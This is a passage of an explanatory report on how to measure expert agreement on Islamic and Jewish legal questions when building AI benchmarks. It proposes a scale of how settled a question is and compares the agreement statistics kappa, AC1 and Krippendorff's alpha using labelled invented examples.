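# Expert agreement on religious-law questions, from settled rulings to cases without precedent

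## What does it mean for experts to agree on a religious-law question?

Religious law is a body of rules that followers of a religion treat as binding. Islamic law (*fiqh* in Arabic) and Jewish law (*halakha* in Hebrew) cover prayer and food as well as marriage, divorce, inheritance, loans, sales and injuries. Christian churches have canon law, which deals more with sacraments, clergy and church government. A person who asks a question in any of these systems usually wants a ruling, which gives the legal status of an act, such as obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and any conditions on it.

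Most believers cannot work out a ruling from the sources themselves, so they ask a specialist. In Islam the specialist is a mufti, a jurist who answers questions from individuals, judges and governments. The mufti's answer, called a fatwa, can be one word or a whole treatise, and unlike a court judgment it is normally not binding. In Judaism the specialist is a posek, who decides how the law applies where earlier authorities are inconclusive or no clear precedent exists. The posek's written answer is called a responsum, and collections of responsa go back some 1,700 years.

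Neither office has a single licensing exam. Teachers traditionally certified a student as ready to give fatwas, and a mufti's standing then depended on a reputation for learning and good character. So a researcher who recruits "qualified experts" in religious law has already chosen whose learning counts.

### Schools, consensus, disagreement and new cases

A school is a tradition of legal method and doctrine within a religion. The four large schools in Sunni Islam are the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. Hanafi jurists in Istanbul and Lahore study the same line of manuals and normally cite the same authorities. From around 1200, legal theorists came to accept that many muftis would follow their school's established positions rather than derive rulings from scripture on their own. Judaism has no exact counterpart to the four schools, though Ashkenazi and Sephardi communities follow partly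 different authorities.

To claim consensus (*ijma'*) is to claim that all qualified jurists of some period or school held the same ruling. An easy example concerns ablution, the washing of the face, arms, head and feet that Muslims perform before prayer. Jurists of every school hold that urinating ends the state of purity, so the worshipper has to wash again.

Jurists knowingly disagree on many other old questions and treat the rival answers as respectable. The Arabic word for this is *ikhtilaf*. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) presents FiqhQA, a test of AI systems, and includes a sample question about holding a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. Muhammad once did this for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia. Abu Hanifa and Malik, from whom the Hanafi and Maliki schools descend, thought this was a privilege of his alone and that others should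 not copy it. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal replied that anyone who claims a special privilege needs evidence for it, and they counted the prayer as prescribed.

The Hebrew word for a disagreement of this kind is *machloket*. In one case from the Talmud, the House of Shammai lit eight lamps on the first night of Hanukkah and one fewer each night after, while the House of Hillel lit one on the first night and added one each night. Jewish practice follows Hillel, but the Talmud preserves both opinions. A recorded disagreement can therefore be settled in practice, so counting the disagreements in the books will overstate how many remain unsettled.

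A new case (*nazila*) is a question that the inherited texts do not address directly. For example, jurists must decide whether meat grown from animal cells in a vat counts as meat at all, and whether the source animal must have been slaughtered correctly. Atif and colleagues observe that checking answers is hard even when the answer is known, and harder for completely new questions, because they call for *ijtihad*, a jurist's own reasoning from the sources.

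Novelty comes in degrees, though. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a test that draws on seven schools, asks AI systems to apply the old rule against selling what one does not own to a car that the seller means to buy next week. The jurist mainly has to see that the rule fits this modern case. A vat of cells is further from anything in the manuals. This report therefore places questions on five levels of settledness, from claimed consensus to a new case without close precedent.

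### Three jobs that all go by the name of expert rating

When researchers report that experts rated something, the experts may have done any of three quite different jobs.

In the ruling task, experts answer the legal question themselves. In the attribution task, they judge whether a given answer correctly states the position of a named school, regardless of whether they agree with that position. In the reasoning task, they judge the quality of an answer's reasoning: whether the texts it cites exist and are relevant, whether its analogies hold, and whether its conclusion follows by methods that the school accepts.

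One question is enough to pull these apart. Does touching one's spouse invalidate ablution?

The schools of Islamic law have argued for more than a thousand years about whether touch between a man and a woman breaks ablution. Göç (2008) reviews their positions in *Lemsü’n-nisâ”nın Abdeste Etkisi Konusundaki Fıkhî Tartışmalar* (roughly, "legal debates on the effect of touching women on ablution"). Hanafis say that touch, with or without desire, does not break ablution unless the contact is very intimate. Shafi'is say that any direct skin contact between a man and a woman breaks it, even without desire. Malikis, and Hanbalis in their best-known view, say that touch breaks it only when desire is present.

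Much of the disagreement comes from one verb in the Qur'an. A verse on purification lists "or you have touched women" among the situations in which a person who finds no water should use clean earth. If the verb means physical contact, al-Shafi'i's position follows naturally, but if it is a euphemism for intercourse, the verse doesn't apply to a hand on the shoulder.

Modern muftis still disagree. The Shafi'i scholar Amjad Rasheed, in an answer on the website IslamQA.org, defends the literal reading. He cites another Qur'anic passage in which people touch something "with their hands", and sayings of the Prophet that use the same verb for contact short of intercourse. The Mufti of Federal Territory's Office, an official fatwa body in Malaysia, lists skin contact between a man and a woman who could lawfully marry among the things that annul ablution. The fatwa website About Islam gives more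 weight to the view that only touch with lust does so. IslamQA.info's *Is wudoo’ invalidated by touching a woman?* (a different site from IslamQA.org) sets out al-Shafi'i's position and calls it the weakest of the scholarly views.

If Rasheed and the IslamQA.info fatwa's author sat on the same panel, they would disagree on the ruling task. But if the attribution task gave them an AI answer that reads "according to the Shafi'i school, touching one's wife breaks ablution", both should mark it correct. One accepts the position and the other thinks it is badly supported, but they agree that the school holds it. A study that reported only "expert agreement" could therefore describe this pair as unanimous or split, depending on which task it gave them.

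The wording of the question matters almost as much as the task. Göç's account yields the following answers for two more specific versions.

| School | Brushing a spouse's hand, no desire | Caressing a spouse's bare arm with desire |
|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | Ablution stands | Ablution stands |
| Maliki | Ablution stands | Ablution broken |
| Hanbali (best-known view) | Ablution stands | Ablution broken |
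| Shafi'i | Ablution broken | Ablution broken |

Suppose one jurist from each school sits on a panel and follows that school. Four jurists make six pairs. Ask the general question, and the answers are "no", "yes", "only with desire" and "only with desire", so one pair in six agrees. Ask about brushing a hand, and three pairs in six agree, with the Shafi'i alone on one side. Ask about the caress, and again three pairs agree, but the majority has reversed and the Hanafi is now alone. Nobody has changed their mind about anything. (This is arithmetic on the schools' doctrines, and a real panel would be messier.)

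Measured agreement on rulings depends on who sits on the panel, since four Shafi'is would have agreed on every version. It also depends on how many of the relevant facts the question specifies. A mufti traditionally answers on the facts in the query and is supposed to say when they are insufficient. A rater given a fixed test item may have no way to do this and will then fill in the missing facts without saying so. Two raters who hold the same view of the law can therefore give different answers because they pictured different kinds of touch.

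Attribution is easier than ruling, but simple lookup isn't enough because schools have internal disputes. Göç documents many on this one question. Shafi'is have two opinions on whether the person who is touched also loses ablution (the more accepted opinion is yes), and two on touching close relatives. Among the early Hanafis, Abu Hanifa and Abu Yusuf held that very intimate contact breaks ablution in itself, while their colleague Muhammad al-Shaybani required an actual discharge. Malikis hold that a kiss on the mouth breaks ablution whether or not anyone enjoys it. If an answer says "Malikis say that touch breaks ablution only with desire", a strict rater could therefore call it incomplete and a lenient one could accept it, even though both know Maliki law well.

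Experts can also use the same word for different rulings. Atif and colleagues note that *wajib*, a word for an obligatory act, has a specific technical sense in the Hanafi school, while other schools use it as an equivalent of *fard*, the ordinary term for a duty. Two raters from different schools who both write "wajib" may therefore not have given the same ruling. Answers can also match in substance even when they are phrased differently.

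The reasoning task differs from the other two. Göç reports a dispute among Shafi'is over a story told by Aisha, the Prophet's wife. One night she felt around for him in the dark, and her hand fell on his feet while he was prostrate in prayer. He carried on praying. Some Shafi'is conclude that touching breaks ablution but being touched does not. Others answer that a piece of cloth may have lain between her hand and his feet. A rater could give both arguments good marks, since each uses accepted evidence in an accepted way, and still think that only one gets the law right. A rater could also fail an answer that reaches the right ruling by citing a nonexistent saying of the Prophet. I would guess that, on old questions, raters agree least on this task, because judging whether an answer "argues well" depends more on taste than judging whether it "states the Shafi'i position".

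### Why AI tests need experts to agree, and the hypothesis

Testing an AI system requires a standard of correctness, as does any training method that rewards some answers over others. In religious law, that standard usually comes from experts, either directly or through their books.

FiqhQA draws its 120 questions, on matters such as prayer, fasting, pilgrimage and marriage, from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, a reference work that sets out the positions of the four Sunni schools side by side. Atif and colleagues stored a separate reference answer for each school, in Arabic and in English, which makes 960 question-answer pairs. The question about the absent funeral, for example, has one correct answer per school. They included only established positions and left out fatwas, which they describe as more specific and more adaptable to context. Human annotators compared a sample of AI answers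 with the reference answers.

For IslamicLegalBench, one professor of Islamic law read 38 legal texts and extracted 271 questions with answers, which the team expanded into 718 test items. Two other experts graded a sample of AI outputs against the resulting reference answers. Elmahjub and colleagues saw no need to measure agreement on the reference answers themselves, because the professor had taken them directly from authoritative sources.

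That defence is fair for attribution, where the source text can settle most arguments, but it doesn't apply to rulings on new cases, where there is no page to extract from. Elmahjub and colleagues also write that evaluation across schools should look at coherence within each school's method and not at a single correct answer. But in their own scoring, they compared final answers with a reference and left out intermediate reasoning. When two experts agree in a study of this kind, they agree that one text matches another, and they might rule quite differently without the reference answer.

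New cases have no such reference answer. If no school has a position, raters have nothing to check an attribution against, and a rater who tries anyway has to predict what the school would say, which is close to giving a ruling. Only 12 of the 718 items in IslamicLegalBench ask for law applied to novel facts, so even very high agreement across the whole test would reveal little about agreement on new cases.

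The hypothesis is that qualified experts agree less in their rulings as questions move from long-settled law towards cases that no school has ruled on. On a settled question, experts who trained on the same books repeat the rulings in them. Jewish law further limits disagreement on such questions because, on a widely held Orthodox view, later authorities generally cannot dispute the rulings of earlier eras without support from other early authorities. On a new case, experts have to decide which old rule best fits the facts, and two competent people can decide differently.

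But muftis still give opposite answers to the ablution question, even though it is ancient and the schools have documented it in great detail, so one should be cautious about assuming that older questions produce more agreement. Some new questions are also probably easy. If a chemist invented a new intoxicant, most Muslim jurists would presumably apply the prohibition of wine. Agreement might therefore be lowest somewhere in the middle of the scale, among old disputes that nobody expects to resolve, and a study that compared only consensus questions with new cases would miss this.

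No published study appears to have asked the same panel of jurists questions across the full range, from settled rulings to cases without precedent. That agreement declines as questions become less settled is therefore still a hypothesis, and the evidence on it is so far indirect.

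## How can questions be graded by how settled they are?

To test whether agreement declines as questions become less settled, a researcher first has to rank the questions by how settled they are. The five-level scale below is a proposed way to do this, and no published study appears to have used it. The examples are real questions from Islamic law.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claimed consensus across schools | Must a woman take a full ritual bath once the bleeding after childbirth has stopped? |
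| 2 | Settled within each school, though schools differ | May people hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere? |
| 3 | Disputed within a school | If one spouse touches the other's skin and neither feels desire, does the one who is touched lose ablution? |
| 4 | New case with a close precedent | May a dealer sell a car that he means to buy next week? |
| 5 | New case without a close precedent | May an AI system issue fatwas? |

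Each placement is based on texts. Ibn al-Mundhir, a jurist (d. 930) famous for his lists of consensus claims, wrote that scholars agree on the bath after childbirth. Akcan (2025), in *İbnü'l-Münzir'in İcmâ İddialarına İki Hidâye Şârihi'nin Yaklaşımı ve Bu İddiaların Tahlili* (roughly, "two commentators' approach to Ibn al-Mundhir's consensus claims"), looked for a jurist who disagreed and found none, not even a marginal one. The funeral question belongs at level 2 because the four Sunni schools split two against two in FiqhQA's reference answers.

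The level 3 example comes from Göç, who found two opinions on it among Shafi'is. Hanafis don't disagree about it, since they hold that an ordinary touch doesn't break anyone's ablution. A question's level is therefore specific to a school, and whoever grades the question should record the school.

Elmahjub and colleagues name the precedent for the car sale at level 4, which is the rule against selling what one does not own. Level 5 is the hardest to document because the coder (the person who assigns the level) has to show that no precedent exists. Classical authors described the mufti as a person and did not consider machines. Ibn 'Abd al-Barr, whom Elmahjub and colleagues cite, required moral integrity and a commitment to justice. But a coder could object that older jurists discussed whether a believer may act on a ruling found in a book, and that a chatbot is close enough to a book. If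 this persuaded the other coders, the question would move to level 4.

The scale should also apply to Jewish law if communities replace schools. Traditional Ashkenazi practice forbids rice at Passover, but most Sephardi communities eat it, so that question would go at level 2.

### Two dimensions in one scale

The scale mixes disagreement among jurists with distance from the inherited texts. Levels 1 to 3 all contain questions that those texts address, and they differ in how much jurists dispute the answer. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in how far the case is from the texts, so they don't show how much jurists disagree about it.

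That omission matters, because jurists can give similar answers even when a question is far from precedent. Elmahjub and colleagues report that Nahdlatul Ulama, a large Indonesian Muslim organisation, prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas. Iranian clerical leaders warn that robots can't replace senior clerics, and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy wants qualified scholars to vet any AI output on religious matters. These bodies differ on details, but none would let a machine act as a mufti on its own. Jurists are openly divided, however, on brain death, which is also far from anything in the classical manuals.

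A new case can also raise an old dispute. Suppose a congregation wants to hold a funeral prayer by video link for someone about to be buried abroad. Jurists already disagree about whether the prayer may be said for an absent body, and they would presumably divide the same way here. The car sale and the video funeral are both at level 4, but the funeral would probably cause much more disagreement.

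A study should give each question two scores. The dispute score could be 0 when coders find no dissent, 1 when schools disagree, and 2 when jurists within a school disagree. The distance score could be 0 when the texts address the case directly, 1 when they contain a close precedent, and 2 when they do neither. For a new case, the dispute score would come from the nearest precedent and any rulings jurists have already published. If neither exists, the coder should write "unknown" rather than 0.

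Two scores with three values each make nine combinations. The five-level scale gives separate levels only to the three combinations with a distance of 0 and groups the other six into levels 4 and 5. So if experts agree less at level 4 than at level 1, a researcher who recorded only the level can't tell whether novelty caused the drop or whether the new cases happened to involve old disputes.

### What panels of one school and of several should show

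The scale's predictions depend on the panel. Suppose that twelve jurists answer the first three example questions, and that each follows the position of his or her school. Suppose also that two in three Shafi'is follow the more accepted opinion that the touched spouse's ablution breaks. The table gives the share of the 66 possible pairs of jurists that agree.

| Question | Twelve Shafi'is | Three jurists from each of the four Sunni schools |
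|---|---|---|
| Level 1: bath after childbirth | 100% | 100% |
| Level 2: absent funeral | 100% | 45% |
| Level 3: touched spouse | 52% | 70% |

On the absent funeral, the mixed panel splits into two camps of six. Each camp contains 15 agreeing pairs, so 30 of the panel's 66 pairs agree. The Shafi'i panel is unanimous, so it would report the same question as completely settled.

On the question of the touched spouse, the mixed panel agrees more than the Shafi'i panel, which reverses the earlier order. The twelve Shafi'is split eight to four. The mixed panel splits ten to two, because one of its three Shafi'is joins all nine jurists from the other schools in saying that ablution stands. The mixed panel therefore agrees more at level 3 than at level 2. Agreement should be expected to fall steadily from level to level only in a panel of one school, so a different pattern in a mixed panel doesn't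 refute that expectation.

Doctrine can't supply such figures for levels 4 and 5, but it suggests what to look for. Jurists of one school use the same manuals, so on a case with a close precedent they will probably start from the same rule and agree more often than a mixed panel does. Without a close precedent this difference should shrink, at least if a school mainly teaches its members rules. If it also teaches them a way of reasoning that leads to similar answers on unfamiliar questions, the single-school panel should still agree more often. Giving both panels the same items could test which is true.

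### Why coders must grade from texts before anyone rates

Using the panel's answers instead of library research to decide which questions are settled makes the result circular. If "settled" means that nearly all raters agreed, then agreement is high on settled questions by definition, and the study would find that agreement declines as questions become less settled, however the experts answered.

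Suppose that ten raters answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. At least nine of the ten will give the same answer on about 21 questions, which the researcher labels "settled". They will split five to five on about 246 others, which the researcher labels "disputed". Pairs of raters agree at least 80% of the time on the first group and 44% of the time on the second. Chance alone produces what looks like a strong relation between settledness and agreement, because the same answers are used both to label the questions and to measure agreement.

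The same problem can occur in milder forms. A coder who has seen the ratings may be quicker to find a "close precedent" for a case on which everyone agreed. If panel members wrote the published fatwas from which coders take the dispute score, the study partly compares these people with themselves. A researcher may also reword or drop items after raters disagree on them, which removes genuine disputes along with bad questions. Coders can prevent these problems by fixing the wording, grading every item from a closed list of texts, and publishing or at least locking the grades before the first rater begins.

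### Why existing difficulty scales are no substitute

Several tests of AI systems already sort their questions into levels, but these levels measure how much learning or reasoning a question demands rather than how settled it is.

Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026), in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, present IslamicFaithQA, a set of 3,810 questions. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 grade each question from 1 ("very easy", mostly factual recall) to 5 ("very hard", expert analysis that balances competing interests). They kept only questions with a single answer grounded in the texts, so even a question graded 5 is supposed to have one correct answer. They left disputed cases to future work.

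IslamicTurathBench sorts its questions into beginner, intermediate and advanced tiers. Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, based the tiers on the stage of study at which a student would meet the source book and the kind of thinking the question requires, from remembering up to evaluating. Their advanced tier includes weighing conflicting views and deriving rulings for new cases. But where a question could have several valid answers, they name the source, author or school, which turns it into an attribution task with a fixed answer. All six of their source books on jurisprudence are by Shafi'i jurists, so differences between schools rarely arise.

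Elmahjub and colleagues used expert judgement to assign the questions in IslamicLegalBench to three complexity tiers, a method they acknowledge is subjective. The tiers follow a law student's traditional progress from memorising rulings to deriving them. The 97 items in the top tier include both comparisons of old opinions and applications of old rules to new facts. One sample item contrasts Abu Hanifa with his pupil Abu Yusuf on an investment contract, a dispute within the Hanafi school (level 3), and another is the car sale (level 4). Low agreement on this tier therefore wouldn't show which kind of question had caused it.

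A question can be difficult and still be settled. Dividing an estate among a dozen relatives can take a page of fractions but have only one answer within a school. Whether touching one's spouse breaks ablution can be answered in a word, yet the schools disagree. Difficulty and a lack of settled law can both lower agreement among raters, but for different reasons. Raters will mostly disagree about the estate because someone made a mistake, while they will disagree about ablution because they follow different law. A study of settledness should therefore also record difficulty, so that researchers can compare questions that are about equally hard.

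### What earlier jurists and theologians graded

Muslim jurists have been sorting questions into agreed and disputed for over a millennium. Their lists are the obvious source of level 1 questions, though they are less reliable than one might hope.

Joseph Schacht's *Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* (1950) describes how the early schools of Islamic law separated the consensus of all Muslims on essentials from the consensus of scholars on points of detail. A study of experts mostly needs questions settled by scholarly consensus. If level 1 consisted of questions like "must Muslims pray?", raters would agree perfectly and the comparison with new cases would be too easy.

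Ibn al-Mundhir's standard for consensus was fairly loose. Akcan points out that Ibn al-Mundhir sometimes claims a consensus and then reports someone who disagreed. For example, he says scholars agree that a traveller making up a four-unit prayer he missed at home must pray all four units, but he also records a different view from the early scholar Hasan al-Basri without criticising it.

Ibn Hazm, an Andalusian jurist who died in 1064, set a much stricter standard. In *Maratib al-Ijma'* ("grades of consensus"), he argues that a consensus is genuine if all Muslims regard anyone who opposes it as an unbeliever. He does not count agreement among the scholars of one city, such as Medina or Kufa, or an opinion of one of the Prophet's Companions merely because no other Companion is known to have opposed it. He also rejects cases in which one generation settled on one of the opinions that an earlier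 generation had left open.

He worded at least some entries so that known dissenters could accept them. In a passage on political leadership, which the online library usul.ai files under *Maratib al-ʿUlum*, he states an agreement only about a ruler descended from Ali, the Prophet's son-in-law. He explains that the Zaydis, a Shi'i school, dispute whether anyone else may rule. He thinks they are wrong, but says that a statement of consensus has to fit what everyone holds. Similarly, in his entry on the call to prayer in *Maratib al-Ijma'*, he writes that a caller who uses a certain wording has done his duty, then adds a report that the Companion Ibn Umar used a different one.

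"Who may rule?" was a disputed question, but Ibn Hazm found a narrower question within it that he could list as agreed. Small changes in wording can move an item between levels, so coders have to grade the exact sentence that raters will see.

Ibn Taymiyya (1263–1328), a religious scholar and reformer from Damascus (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Ibn Taymiyya*), wrote a critique of Ibn Hazm's list. He says a scholar can sincerely but mistakenly believe in a consensus because he never heard of the dissent. He adds that Ibn Hazm departs from some of the rulings he lists as agreed. He says Ibn Hazm also makes this mistake himself when he claims that all Muslims regard an opponent of consensus as an unbeliever. Many scholars do not, and their disagreement appears in many books. Even Ibn Hazm did not call al-Nazzam an unbeliever, though al-Nazzam denied that consensus was a proof.

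Akcan tested ten consensus claims that two fifteenth-century commentators on the *Hidaya*, a Hanafi manual, had quoted from Ibn al-Mundhir. He searched the legal literature for dissent, and five of the ten claims failed. In one of these, Ibn al-Mundhir claimed a consensus that the punishment for stealing an enslaved child too young to understand what was happening is the loss of a hand. But Abu Yusuf had ruled against this, reasoning that an enslaved person is both property and a human being, which creates a doubt, and doubt rules out the fixed punishment. Abu Hanifa disagreed with him. A coder who relied only on Ibn al-Mundhir's list would put this question at level 1, but checking the Hanafi manuals as well would move it to level 3.

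Ten claims from two books aren't a random sample, and Akcan warns against generalising from them. But *The Agreement of the Mujtahids and Its Impact* also observes that scholars have reported a consensus on questions that a few jurists had disputed. I'd therefore read "claimed" in the definition of level 1 literally, and require both a named claim and a search for dissent in the books of every school on the panel.

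Writers also introduce errors when they quote earlier claims of consensus. The commentator al-Ayni reported a consensus on the funeral prayer for a dead infant in one book and for a miscarried one in another, but Ibn al-Mundhir had claimed it only for an infant who was known to have lived and had made a sound. Coders should therefore check Ibn al-Mundhir's original list.

Legal theorists also graded proofs as certain (*qat'i*) or probable (*zanni*), and a consensus could be either. In the Hanafi theory that Akcan describes, an explicit consensus of the Companions is the only kind whose rejection takes a person out of Islam. A tacit consensus, in which some jurists spoke and the rest stayed silent, is weaker, and so is any consensus of a later generation. Jurists must still follow all of them in practice. None of the five claims that Akcan upheld reached the strongest grade, mostly because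 nobody can trace an explicit statement from each Companion.

Catholic theologians developed a comparable ranking, the "theological notes". A typical manual ranked doctrines from *de fide* (a matter of faith) through "theologically certain" down to "common opinion" and "probable opinion". Matching censures indicated how serious it was to deny each kind, with heresy as the worst.

Both rankings mainly measure how strong the authority behind a teaching is, which isn't quite the same as how many experts accept it. Every jurist on a panel could accept a ruling that rests only on a probable proof, for example. The Catholic "common opinion" comes closest to measuring agreement, because it describes what theologians generally hold on a point the Church has left open.

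### Dates and disagreement between coders

Assigning a level also requires dating the agreement. Akcan upheld the claim that spouses inherit from each other if one dies during the waiting period after a revocable divorce, although the Companion Ibn al-Zubayr is said to have disagreed. The commentator Ibn al-Humam replied that a tacit consensus had formed before Ibn al-Zubayr became a jurist, so his later dissent did not count. Akcan still finds it strange that a Companion would contradict an existing consensus. Whether this is a level 1 question depends on when one thinks the agreement formed and whether later dissent can undo it. Ibn Taymiyya lists both kinds of timing problem (agreement after an earlier dispute, and dissent before the agreeing generation has died out) among the things that jurists never settled.

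The grades of new cases change faster. If the schools' standard reference works begin to include a position on AI-issued fatwas, that question will leave level 5 within a few years. Coders should therefore grade all items against texts published by the same cut-off date, and raters should answer soon after that date.

Two careful coders may grade the same question differently. For six of his ten claims, Akcan also reports the verdict in an encyclopedia of consensus published in 2012. He and the encyclopedia's researcher agree on five. They disagree on whether a wife loses her inheritance if her husband divorced her irrevocably while he was healthy and then died during her waiting period. The researcher found no dissent and upheld the consensus. Akcan thinks the researcher was hasty and cites Maliki books that let a widow inherit in some such cases. The overall agreement is encouraging, but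 Akcan had read the encyclopedia, so the two judgements aren't independent.

A study should have at least two coders grade every item independently and report how often they agreed on the dispute score and the distance score separately. A combined figure would hide which score is unreliable. Bhatia and colleagues, for instance, average their annotators' agreement over difficulty and topic, so readers can't tell how reliable the difficulty grades are.

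Errors in coding also make a real decline look smaller. Suppose pairs of experts truly agree 95% of the time on level 1 questions and 60% of the time on level 3 questions, a gap of 35 points. If one in five questions in each group belongs in the other, measured agreement becomes 88% and 67%, a gap of 21 points. With only a few dozen questions, ordinary variation between questions could easily hide a gap of that size.

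## How is agreement measured, and when does the statistic mislead?

After coders have graded the items and experts have rated them, a researcher has to reduce several hundred answers to one measure of agreement per level. Several statistics can do this, but on the same ratings, one popular statistic can show agreement falling as questions become less settled while another shows it rising.

### Percent agreement and the correction for chance

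Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. With a larger panel, researchers count pairs of raters. If n raters answer an item and n₁ of them choose the first answer, n₂ the second and so on, then the share of pairs that agree is

[n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)]

and the panel's percent agreement is the average of this share over all items.

The weakness of percent agreement is that people who guess also agree sometimes. Two raters who toss coins to choose between "correct" and "incorrect" will agree on about half the items. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures for language researchers, adds that the problem is worse when one answer is much more common than the rest. Most agreement coefficients therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

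coefficient = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that nobody observes Pₑ directly. It comes from a model of how raters would answer by chance, and different coefficients use different models.

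Cohen's kappa, which is used for two raters, calculates chance agreement (Pₑ) by assuming that each rater answers at random but in his or her usual proportions. If one rater marks 60% of answers correct and the other 70%, by chance both would say "correct" on 42% of items and "incorrect" on 12%, so Pₑ is 0.54.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, that uses a different chance term. With two possible answers, this term is Pₑ = 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of "correct" answers across the raters.

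### An example in which kappa reverses the result

Suppose two jurists mark each of an AI system's answers to 100 settled questions and 100 new cases as "correct" or "incorrect". The numbers are invented.

| | Settled questions | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "correct" | 94 | 35 |
| Only the first jurist says "correct" | 3 | 15 |
| Only the second jurist says "correct" | 3 | 15 |
| Both say "incorrect" | 0 | 35 |

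On the settled questions they agree 94 times out of 100, and each jurist says "correct" 97 times. For kappa,

Pₑ = 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9418

kappa = (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) = −0.0018 / 0.0582 ≈ −0.03

For AC1,

Pₑ = 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0582

AC1 = (0.94 − 0.0582) / (1 − 0.0582) = 0.8818 / 0.9418 ≈ 0.94

They agree on 70 of the 100 new cases, and each jurist says "correct" 50 times. Expected chance agreement is then 0.50 for both coefficients, so both equal (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

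| | Settled questions | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 94% | 70% |
| Kappa | −0.03 | 0.40 |
| AC1 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The jurists' agreement is 24 percentage points lower on the new cases than on settled law. But a researcher who reported only kappa would conclude that they agree no better than chance on settled law and noticeably better than chance on new cases, and would count this as evidence against the hypothesis.

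### Why kappa falls when most answers are the same

Feinstein and Cicchetti described this problem in *High agreement but low Kappa* (1990), and statisticians now call it the kappa paradox or the prevalence effect. When nearly all answers are the same, Pₑ is close to 1, so observed agreement can exceed it only slightly. On the settled questions the largest possible margin is 0.0582, and six split items out of 100 are enough to eliminate it.

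Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, shows how much kappa can vary for the same raters. In his model, each of two raters has a fixed probability of judging an answer rightly, which is the same for correct and incorrect answers, and their mistakes are independent. Percent agreement then depends only on the raters' skill. If both are right 95% of the time, his formulas give the following values.

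| Share of AI answers that are truly correct | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 97% | 90.5% | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Kappa drops by more than half although the raters are equally good in every row. AC1 changes less, but in the opposite direction. AI systems probably answer consensus questions correctly more often than others, so the settled levels of a study may well look like the bottom row and the other levels like the top one. In that case kappa would hide a real decline, and AC1 would show a small decline that isn't there. (Gwet's model assumes that every item has a right answer, so it fits attribution better than rulings on new cases.)

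*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two raters who agreed on 13 of 14 items. Kappa is zero whenever one rater gives every item the same answer and the other does not, however often they agree. If both raters give that same answer to every item, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports kappa as undefined for one part of its data for this reason. A study of settledness should expect undefined values at level 1, where the ideal result is a unanimous panel.

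The low kappa in the invented example is still somewhat informative. Each jurist rejected three answers, and they never rejected the same one. Two people who each marked 97% of answers "correct" at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The data therefore give no evidence that these jurists can spot the same wrong answers, which matters if experts are meant to catch an AI system's errors. But the hypothesis is about how often experts give the same answer, and kappa is a misleading measure of that.

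### What AC1 assumes

Gwet assumes that raters guess only when they don't know the answer. Agreement by chance requires at least one rater to guess, and with two possible answers a guess produces agreement half the time. Nobody can see how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from the spread of their answers as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers in one category. This estimate is 1 when the answers split evenly and close to 0 when nearly all are the same. Halving it gives the chance term 2p(1 − p).

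This estimate is odd when applied to jurists. On the 100 new cases above, it implies that guessing affected every item. An even split between "permitted" and "forbidden" doesn't show that the jurists were unsure. The answers may have split evenly because the AI system got half the questions wrong, or because the researcher chose the items that way.

AC1 can also be high for raters who pay no attention. Two people who each mark 97% of answers "correct" at random would get an AC1 of about 0.94, the same as the two jurists. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's chance term cannot exceed 0.5, even if some raters answer completely at random.

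*Multi-Label Agreement* reports a further objection, that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and doesn't repair the original estimate. This affects how researchers can use the labels they attach to kappa, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "almost perfect" above 0.80. The statisticians Landis and Koch proposed these labels in 1977 and admitted that the cut-offs were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using them for AC1, whose values are not comparable with kappa's, so an AC1 of 0.94 shouldn't be called "almost perfect" on this scale.

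AC1 still has a practical advantage. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations with several raters and two possible answers in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. A study of religious law should report percent agreement first, then AC1 and kappa, and publish the counts so readers can recalculate all three.

### Larger panels, missing ratings and ordered answers

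Fleiss' kappa extends chance correction to larger panels. It takes observed agreement from the pair formula above and chance agreement from the panel's pooled answers. If the panel gives the possible answers in shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then Pₑ = p₁² + p₂² + …. It needs the same number of ratings for every item. The panel version of AC1 uses the same observed agreement. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives its chance term for k possible answers as

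Pₑ = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + …] / (k − 1)

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated even when some ratings are missing, which is useful because busy muftis will skip items. Alpha is still subject to the prevalence effect. In the invented example, it is −0.03 for the settled questions and 0.40 for the new cases.

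Some disagreements are also bigger than others. Islamic law traditionally sorts acts into obligatory, recommended, permitted, disliked and forbidden. Two jurists who answer "obligatory" and "recommended" are closer than two who answer "obligatory" and "forbidden". Weighted kappa, alpha and AC2 (Gwet's coefficient for ordered answers) can all give partial credit for near misses. A common choice is the quadratic weight, which *PrivDev* (2026) uses with AC2:

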